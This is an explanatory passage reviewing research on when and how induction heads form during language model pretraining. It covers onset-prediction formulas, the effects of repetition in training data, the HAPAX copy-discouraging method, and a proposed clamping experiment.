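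### Predicting when induction heads appear

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* shows that the start of the transition is quite predictable. The researchers trained language models with 50 to 350 million weights while varying the batch size *B* (sequences per update) and the context size *C* (tokens per sequence). They also included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. In each run, they followed the highest matching score of any head and fitted three straight lines to the curve. The first bend marks the onset. Their formula for it is approximately

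updates before onset = 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

tokens before onset = 574,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces updates by 35% and increases tokens by 30%. Model size made no significant difference. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, though part of this agreement is automatic because both numbers include the batch and context sizes. On runs left out of the fit, the formula usually explained 80–90% of the variation in the number of updates.

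Pythia models are trained on batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, so the formula predicts onset at about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. This fits the finer measurements of Pythia 1B, where one head had an induction ratio of 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and the strongest head had a ratio of 125 at 2.1 billion. The date of 6 billion tokens is therefore too late to be the starting point. The 14-million-weight Pythia model doesn't fit the formula, because its score starts its main rise around step 1,200. It is smaller than any model the researchers used for the formula, so the timing may depend on size in very small models.

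The formula rules out the simplest version of steady accumulation, in which the transition comes after a fixed number of tokens. With the same context size, increasing the batch from 16 to 512 sequences means the model trains on almost nine times as many tokens before the transition starts. The number of updates isn't fixed either, so whatever builds up before the transition depends on both the number of updates and the amount of text in each one.

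An induction head could appear at a predictable time even if its parts didn't improve steadily beforehand. In the three-number model of coupled growth, the starting values determine the exact length of the plateau, although the numbers barely change for most of it. Independent parts with fixed learning speeds would also make the timing predictable. But the small differences between runs with three random seeds count against the idea that the model finds the solution by random search.

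### How repetition affects the transition

The same researchers varied how many stretches of training text contained repeated pairs of tokens. More repetition made the matching score rise more steeply after onset but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began. The estimated correlation with onset was −0.64, but there were few runs, so an effect on timing remains possible. A steeper rise might explain why repeating influential samples made heads form faster in the data-attribution experiments.

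Repetition also determines whether induction heads form at all. In another set of 60 models, the researchers controlled two properties of the text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context with something after them, and reliability is the chance that the same token follows again. Induction heads formed when reliability was above roughly

0.156 × frequency^−0.378

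The formula requires a reliability of about 37% if 10% of tokens are repeats of this kind, and about 89% if only 1% are. The models in this experiment had contexts of only 64 tokens, so the exact boundary may not hold for ordinary language models.

The study also compared matching with each head's direct contribution to the correct output. In a model with 125 million weights, both rose abruptly at about the same time. This is consistent with the theoretical result that copying forms first, because the second measure depends on where the head attends. A head that could copy perfectly would still score badly if it attended to the wrong token.

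### Training that discourages copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* trained models with one billion weights on ordinary text, but used a method called HAPAX to remove part of the reward for induction. HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already appeared as a pair in the context. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model continued random repeated sequences with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, reached 93.5%, so having fewer tokens in the loss doesn't explain the difference.

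Matching also rose gradually, over about 1,800 steps, instead of suddenly. The model still learned tasks whose answers it couldn't copy, such as naming a country's capital after seeing five examples with other countries. Over 34 tasks of this kind, average accuracy was 19.5% for HAPAX and 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers excluded the correct answer from the examples, HAPAX did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. In that test, the two models began to learn these tasks at about the same time.

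Olsson and colleagues measured the improvement in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The ordinary model showed the usual jump in this measure, but the jump disappeared in texts where induction could predict neither token. On those texts, the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The measure therefore mainly detects the arrival of copying in this setting.

Matching can still be useful under HAPAX. At every position that counts towards the loss, the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token is a wrong answer, so the model can benefit from finding that token and making it less likely. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest matching scores, six suppressed the token an induction head would copy, compared with two in the ordinary model. Matching can thus develop alongside suppression instead of copying, as it did in the anti-induction heads in Singh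 and colleagues' clamping experiments.

The benefit of suppression is usually small, which may be why matching grew slowly. Suppose a model gives a repeated token a probability of 10%. Raising that to 90% lowers the loss by about 2.2 nats if the token is right, while cutting it to zero lowers the loss by only about 0.1 nats if the token is wrong. The gradual rise under HAPAX therefore doesn't show that matching also grows gradually in ordinary training, where matching lowers the loss much more.

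Another experiment supplied previous-token information to an untrained model. The researchers took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same model with its initial random weights. The highest matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three highest-scoring heads also ranked among the top five in the finished model. Their initial weights may have given them a slight advantage once previous-token information was available. The inserted output also carried everything else the trained model had computed by that layer, so previous-token information may not explain the whole increase.

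### The missing clamping experiment

None of these studies gives a language model a working part of the circuit throughout training and lets it learn the rest. Changing the training text changes how useful several parts are at once, and inserting a trained layer into an untrained model doesn't show how the model would learn the other parts. Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key experiment comes closest, but it doesn't isolate matching or copying.

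Singh and colleagues estimate that clamping takes about three times as much compute per iteration as a progress measure. That is roughly as much as ordinary training, so each clamp would require about one extra training run, though the run could stop soon after the transition. For a model like Pythia 1B, 1,000 updates would probably be enough to see the circuit appear, whereas each of the main HAPAX runs used 19,900.

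Deciding what to supply may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. The ideal attention for an induction head is easy to work out from the text. Each token should attend to whatever followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or to the start of the text if there is none. The ideal output for a previous-token head is less obvious, because the model's encoding of tokens changes during training. Forcing heads to do one job could also interfere with other jobs, as happened when Singh and colleagues made all eight first-layer heads attend to the previous token.

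The two-layer model with 50 million weights from the prediction study would be a practical place to start. Researchers could give one second-layer head perfect induction attention from the first step and measure how soon it learned to copy. In a second run, they could supply the copying ability instead and measure how soon matching developed.
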